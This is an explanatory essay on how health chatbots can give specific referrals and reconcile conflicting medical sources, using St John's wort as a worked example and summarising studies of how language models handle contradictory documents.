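When a chatbot ends every answer with "consult a healthcare professional," the advice doesn't help a user judge whether she needs a doctor, because it appears either way. In Bayesian terms, it has a likelihood ratio of 1. If 5 of every 100 people who ask about a headache need care that day, each of them still has a 5% chance of needing it after reading the disclaimer.

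Suppose the chatbot recommends same-day care to 80% of those who need it and 20% of those who don't. That is 4 of the 5 who need it and 19 of the other 95. Of the 23 people who get this advice, 4 (about 17%) need care that day, compared with 1 (about 1%) of the 77 who don't get it. That difference is useful, but the one person who needs care and isn't advised to get it may feel reassured. A disclaimer would neither have reassured that person nor made them hurry.

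To be useful, a referral has to say whom to see, how soon, and what to ask or tell them.

| What the user describes | Whom to ask | How soon | What to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe headache that came on suddenly | Emergency services | Now | When it started and how quickly it reached its worst |
| Takes sertraline and a triptan, and has been taking St John's wort | Pharmacist | Today, before taking any more of the herb | All three names and doses; whether the medicines are safe to take now |
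| Sertraline has not helped after two months | The doctor who prescribed it | In the next week or two, sooner if things get worse | What has and hasn't changed; whether to adjust the dose or switch |
| Wonders how others coped with nausea in the first weeks | Patient forum | Any time | How long it lasted and what helped |

The third column protects people with emergencies, and the last one helps patients who would otherwise forget or avoid the important question. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), counts preparing questions for a visit among the low-stakes tasks that chatbots can help with. A chatbot can do this well even when it is unsure of the diagnosis. For example, "Tell the pharmacist about the herb" is good advice even if the chatbot has misjudged the interaction.

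A specific referral can also contain errors that a disclaimer can't, as when a chatbot in the British trial gave an Australian emergency number. Telling someone to see the prescribing doctor doesn't help if they got the prescription from an online service and have no regular doctor. The chatbot has to ask which country the user is in and who they can reach, then suggest an affordable option, such as a pharmacist who will answer the question without an appointment.

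None of the trials described above randomly assigned people to get either a disclaimer or a specific referral, so the case for specific referrals rests mainly on this reasoning. A trial would need to count both the people who sought care in time and those who sought care they didn't need, because a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would do very well on the first measure.

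## How an assistant can handle sources that disagree

Two sources can contradict each other without either being wrong, for example because they are about different kinds of patients. Most early work on how language models handle conflicting documents dealt with one kind of conflict at a time, so within a study the model always had the same task, whether that was to pick the newest page, find the single right answer or describe a debate. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argued that the right response depends on why the documents differ.

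Annotators in one study compared search results for 458 questions and labelled the disagreements. To tell a real conflict from a difference in emphasis, they asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. The answers differed but were compatible on 115 questions, and reflected conflicting opinions or research on another 115. On 62 questions some pages were out of date, and only 5 involved misinformation. The researchers had chosen questions likely to produce disagreement, so these proportions don't represent everyday searches.

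Health questions need a slightly different list of causes, because patients differ from one another and many health pages belong to sellers.

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| One source is wrong or out of date | An old page gives a dose that a newer guideline has lowered | The dates and the current guideline; the assistant can drop the old claim |
| The sources concern different patients | A protein-rich diet suits many people with diabetes but can harm those with kidney disease | Asking which group the user belongs to |
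| The sources answer different questions | A trial reports a drug's average effect; a forum member reports that it made them sick | Keeping both claims and labelling each |
| The evidence is unsettled | Well-run trials of one treatment reach different results | Only better research; until then, the assistant can give a range and explain what divides the trials |
| One source has something to sell | A clinic promises results that no hospital reports | Evidence from someone without that interest |

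An assistant that treated every disagreement between sources as a debate would give an outdated dose as much space as the current one, but always choosing one source could lead it to recommend a protein-rich diet to people with kidney disease.

### How medicine ranks evidence

Doctors who review research often rate it with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate all the evidence on one outcome together, such as whether a drug relieves symptoms, instead of rating a single study or publisher. *A systematic review of St. John's wort for major depressive disorder* (Apaydin, Maher and colleagues, 2016) used GRADE's four levels. "High" means the reviewers are very confident that their estimate is close to the true effect, "very low" means the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate, and "moderate" and "low" fall in between.

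Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, give inconsistent results or address the question only indirectly, or if the estimate is too imprecise. A "moderate" rating therefore describes how far to trust the estimate, not how well the treatment works, so even a tiny benefit can have high-quality evidence behind it.

GRADE is a good way to judge average effects, but it covers only what researchers measured. Apaydin and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, found 35 trials of St John's wort with 6,993 patients. Very few of these trials reported relapse or quality of life, many reported side effects poorly, and none was large enough to detect rare ones. If about half of the patients took the herb, a side effect that affects one user in 10,000 had roughly a 70% chance of not appearing in any of the trials.

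Patient forums can fill some of these gaps. Members describe what it was like to stop a treatment, whether it still helped after a year, and what happened when they combined it with something trials had excluded. But a forum has no comparison group, so someone who felt better after a month on a herb can't tell whether the herb, time or the expectation of improvement was responsible. People with dramatic experiences may also be more likely to post. Similar complaints from several members are a reason to investigate a possible side effect, but they can't show how common it is.

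### A procedure in five steps

An assistant could combine these kinds of evidence as follows:

1. Separate the claims. Whether a herb "works" is usually several questions, and the sources may agree on some of them.
2. Attach provenance to each claim.
3. Group the sources that share an origin, since copies add no evidence, and count each group once.
4. Find the cause of any disagreement that remains.
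5. Give a verdict if one side is clearly better supported, a range if the evidence is unsettled, or a question back to the user if the answer depends on her situation.

*ARCagent* (2026) describes a question-answering system for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome) that uses at most two passages from any one source, so that no single guideline dominates. Its developers listed four subjects on which guidelines disagree, including graded exercise therapy, and recorded each guideline's position. If the passages retrieved for a question disagree on one of these subjects, the system instructs the model to mention both positions.

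The weakness is that somebody has to know about the disagreement in advance. The system recognises a listed subject by matching the question against set phrases. When nothing matches, it gives passages about known conflicts a lower priority, so a patient who words her question unusually might never learn that the guidelines disagree.

### Does St John's wort treat depression?

The woman on sertraline might ask a chatbot this question, which contains at least four claims: that the herb works better than a placebo, works as well as an antidepressant, is safe on its own, and is safe with her medicines.

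The best-known evidence on the first two is a review for Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. In *St John's wort for major depression*, Linde, Berner and Kriston (2008) concluded that the extracts tested were better than placebo, were about as effective as standard antidepressants, and had fewer side effects. Apaydin and colleagues reached similar conclusions for mild and moderate depression. In their review, people taking the herb were 1.53 times as likely to improve as people taking a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.97). If 35 of every 100 people improved on a placebo, about 54 would improve on the herb, with a plausible range of 42 to 69. The researchers rated this evidence as moderate.

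Official advice is less favourable. NCCIH's *5 Things To Know About St. John’s Wort and Depression* describes the evidence as not conclusive. NCCIH official Craig Hopp acknowledges in MedShadow's *It’s a Gamble* that symptoms fall strongly among people who take the herb, but adds that "you get the same response from the placebo".

Several of the sources she might find have the same origin. NutraIngredients' *St John’s wort works for depression, says review* (2008) and a New Hope story (2008), both written for the supplement trade, report on the Cochrane review. The RAND team considered every trial in that review when preparing its own, so the two reviews rest largely on the same trials. Worst Pills, Best Pills, an American consumer newsletter, uses the RAND review to argue against taking the herb. It points out that trials generally lasted no more than 12 weeks, that products have no proper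 standards for potency or purity, and that the herb interacts with many medicines. The newsletter and the reviewers agree on most of the facts but differ on how much uncertainty a patient should accept.

The trials also had conflicting results. According to the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm, the Cochrane review found that patients in German-speaking countries were 1.78 times as likely to improve on the herb as on a placebo. Patients elsewhere were only 1.07 times as likely, a benefit that could be due to chance. If 35 in 100 patients improved on a placebo, about 62 would improve on the herb at the first ratio and 37 at the second. An average of the two ratios would not describe either group of trials well.

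There are several possible explanations:

- **Bias.** Smaller trials found larger effects, as tends to happen when unfavourable small trials go unpublished. Linde and colleagues could not rule out that some small German-language trials overestimated the benefit.
- **Different patients.** Discover magazine's *St John's Wort - The Perfect Antidepressant, If You're German* suggests that doctors in different countries may use "depression" for different conditions, since the diagnosis covers both people who cry and comfort-eat and people who can't eat or sleep.
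- **Different products.** The review *Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders* suggests that varying doses and formulations may explain the inconsistent results. But arznei-telegramm reports that differences between preparations did not explain the gap.
- **Commercial interest.** Of the five researchers who ran a favourable trial with 332 patients, reported by Kasper, Anghelescu and colleagues (2006), in *Superior efficacy of St John's wort extract WS® 5570 compared to placebo*, two worked for the herbal manufacturer Schwabe.

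Bias in small trials is the explanation with the most support, since both the Cochrane review and the earlier *St John's wort for depression* (2005) found weaker effects in larger trials. Schwabe's involvement is a reason to look for independent trials, but it doesn't prove that Kasper and colleagues were wrong. Independent trials don't settle the matter either. In a 2002 trial funded by NCCIH, neither St John's wort nor the antidepressant sertraline did better than placebo. Because the trial didn't detect the benefit of an established drug, it is weak evidence that the herb has none.

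The sources agree much more closely about taking the herb with other medicines. NCCIH's *St. John's Wort and Depression* warns that it can weaken birth control pills, the blood thinner warfarin, the heart drug digoxin, and some HIV and cancer drugs. Mayo Clinic tells people not to take it with triptans. These warnings are consistent with the reviews' finding that the herb caused fewer side effects than antidepressants, because that finding comes from people who took it instead of an antidepressant.

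She can learn from forum posts what to watch for, but not how likely it is. One member might write that the herb lifted their mood within weeks, another that it did nothing, and a third that it made them drowsy, as someone on Beyond Blue remembered. All three could be accurate whether the herb works as well as the German trials suggest or barely works at all.

The table shows two replies that a chatbot could give her, assuming it knows she takes sertraline.

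| A reply that hides the conflict | A reply that reconciles the sources |
|---|---|
| Yes. Research shows that St John's wort is as effective as standard antidepressants and has fewer side effects. It can interact with some medicines, so check with your doctor before you start. | Don't add it to your sertraline. Together they can raise serotonin to dangerous levels. On its own, it may help with mild or moderate depression, but nobody is sure how much. Reviews by Cochrane (2008) and RAND (2016) found it about as good as antidepressants, but they used largely the same trials. In Cochrane's analysis, trials from German-speaking countries found a clear benefit over placebo and trials elsewhere found little or none, perhaps because small trials exaggerated it. There is little research on severe depression. Are you asking because the sertraline isn't helping? If so, your prescriber can change the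 dose or the drug. Please don't stop it on your own. |

The reply on the left could cite a good source for every sentence, and a reader who checked the links would find nothing wrong. But it might persuade her to swap an effective drug for an uncertain one, and it never mentions the dangerous combination. The other reply includes a verdict on the combination, a range for the benefit, and a question about why she is asking. Because it is about four times as long, the warning has to come first in case she stops reading.

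### What sways a model when documents conflict

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell which of two contradictory web pages was right. Each of the 920 pairs of pages gave opposite answers to one of 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Experts had already established the right answers from scientific evidence. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) repeated the test with six smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

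| What the model received | GPT-4o, correct answers | Six open models, average |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| The correct page | 97.5% | 91.6% |
| The incorrect page | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 81.1% | 71.4% |

The last two rows differ only in the order of the pages. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the open models' answers. A chatbot user normally can't see the order in which the system passes pages to the model, so she can't notice this effect. Averaged over both orders, the open models scored 77.0%, worse than with no pages, while GPT-4o still scored higher with pages than without.

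The models' confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. When the open models had only the incorrect page, they were on average no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Han and colleagues had more success with a score that combined a model's confidence with a separate estimate of whether it was confidently wrong. Declining to answer the questions with the worst scores left a more accurate set.

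These experiments exaggerate the problem in some ways. The researchers told the models to answer from the pages, so a model that repeated a bad page was partly following instructions. They also allowed only "yes" or "no" answers and tested models that are older or smaller than the ones behind current chatbots.

Repeating a claim can influence a language model more than who made it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models chose between conflicting facts about invented people and places. Most favoured information from a government over a newspaper, and a newspaper over an individual or a social media user. But when the social media user's version appeared twice, every model came to prefer it, even though the same user was the source both times. When that version appeared once and was credited to two users, the models kept favouring the government, so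 they were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore their original preferences. Additional training worked better on the one small model tested. The facts were not medical, so the effect may be larger or smaller for health questions. The result is still a good reason to group sources by origin before the model writes its answer. Otherwise, two trade stories about one Cochrane review might outweigh an official page that appears once.

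Drawing a conclusion from many studies is harder than choosing between two pages. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned Cochrane reviews into questions and compared AI answers with the reviewers' conclusions, fact by fact. On 268 recent questions, 56.3% of Google's AI Overviews contained at least one claim that contradicted the review, although the review was available online. The same was true of 50.8% of answers from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians.

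These percentages may sound worse than they are, because one contradicted fact in a long answer was enough to count. The AI model that judged the facts agreed with two doctors about 70% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. But the errors were often in combining the evidence, the step that matters most when sources disagree. When the researchers read 20 logs of AI agents at work, they found such mistakes in 18, such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was. They found mistakes in finding or choosing sources in only 6. Newer models do better, though even the best had not come close to the reviewers.

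### Whether to settle a disagreement or show it

Researchers disagree about how a model should answer when studies conflict. Cattan and colleagues want it to describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, want it to weigh the studies and commit to the better-supported conclusion, mentioning the opposing findings as limitations.

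Researchers gave eight models small sets of research abstracts, including 780 sets with a conflict that the abstracts did not explain. Even when told that the conflict was real and that they should choose a side, the models matched the human reviewers' conclusion on only 4.1% to 33.9% of these sets. In 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to any main conclusion. The researchers call this an entrenched bias toward hedging. But they ran GPT-6.1 Terra with its reasoning switched off and Gemini 3.6 Flash with very little, so both might do better with more reasoning.

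Some of the hedging may also have been reasonable. One question was how ANP, a hormone from the heart, affects renin, an enzyme from the kidneys. Two of the four rat studies supplied reported that ANP stimulates renin, but the reviewers chose the opposite conclusion. Under Cattan and colleagues' guidance, an answer that set out both findings would have been right. In 42% of its failures, Gemini, the most decisive model, instead of hedging chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not preferred.

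A practical reason for a chatbot to settle disagreements between sources is that most people won't do it themselves, since they rarely open even one of the links in an answer. If the chatbot only lists three conflicting sources, it leaves the work to someone who probably has less medical knowledge than it does and who may choose the source she likes best. She also needs to decide whether to take a tablet tonight, and being told that studies disagree doesn't help her decide.

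The argument against letting an assistant settle disagreements between sources is that a widely used assistant makes the same mistake for everyone. Suppose it settles 90 of 100 disputed questions correctly, while people who compare pages themselves are right 70% of the time. Its users are wrong on 10 questions instead of 30, a large improvement. But on those 10 questions all its users are wrong, whereas about 70 in 100 people who compared pages themselves would have the right answer and could correct a friend. These figures are invented, but Jung and colleagues' results show that such errors are common enough to matter.

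Schuster and colleagues add that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They think it is generally good to trust institutions, but note that lobbyists can capture them and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official view. In medicine, an assistant that always ranked patients' accounts below official pages would be slow to pick up a side effect that patients had noticed and trials had missed.

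People may also lose the habit of judging evidence if an assistant always does it for them, though those who rarely compare sources now have less of that habit to lose. Wardle and colleagues worry about tools that give people one answer instead of a way to investigate several. Of their 27 participants, 11 found answers from Alexa or AI Overviews too brief or too confident to be useful, in some cases because they left out opposing views. One wanted "a better range of answers" to health questions than ChatGPT gave. But each interview lasted an hour at most, so the study can't show whether people's judgment declines with use.

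The two camps partly agree, because Zhang, Ma and colleagues also require the answer to include the opposing findings. An assistant can commit to a conclusion and still name the strongest evidence against it, with a link. This adds a sentence or two, and it lets a user, her doctor or an auditor notice when the assistant has weighed the evidence badly. The more dangerous a wrong choice would be, the more important it is to state the conclusion first and plainly.
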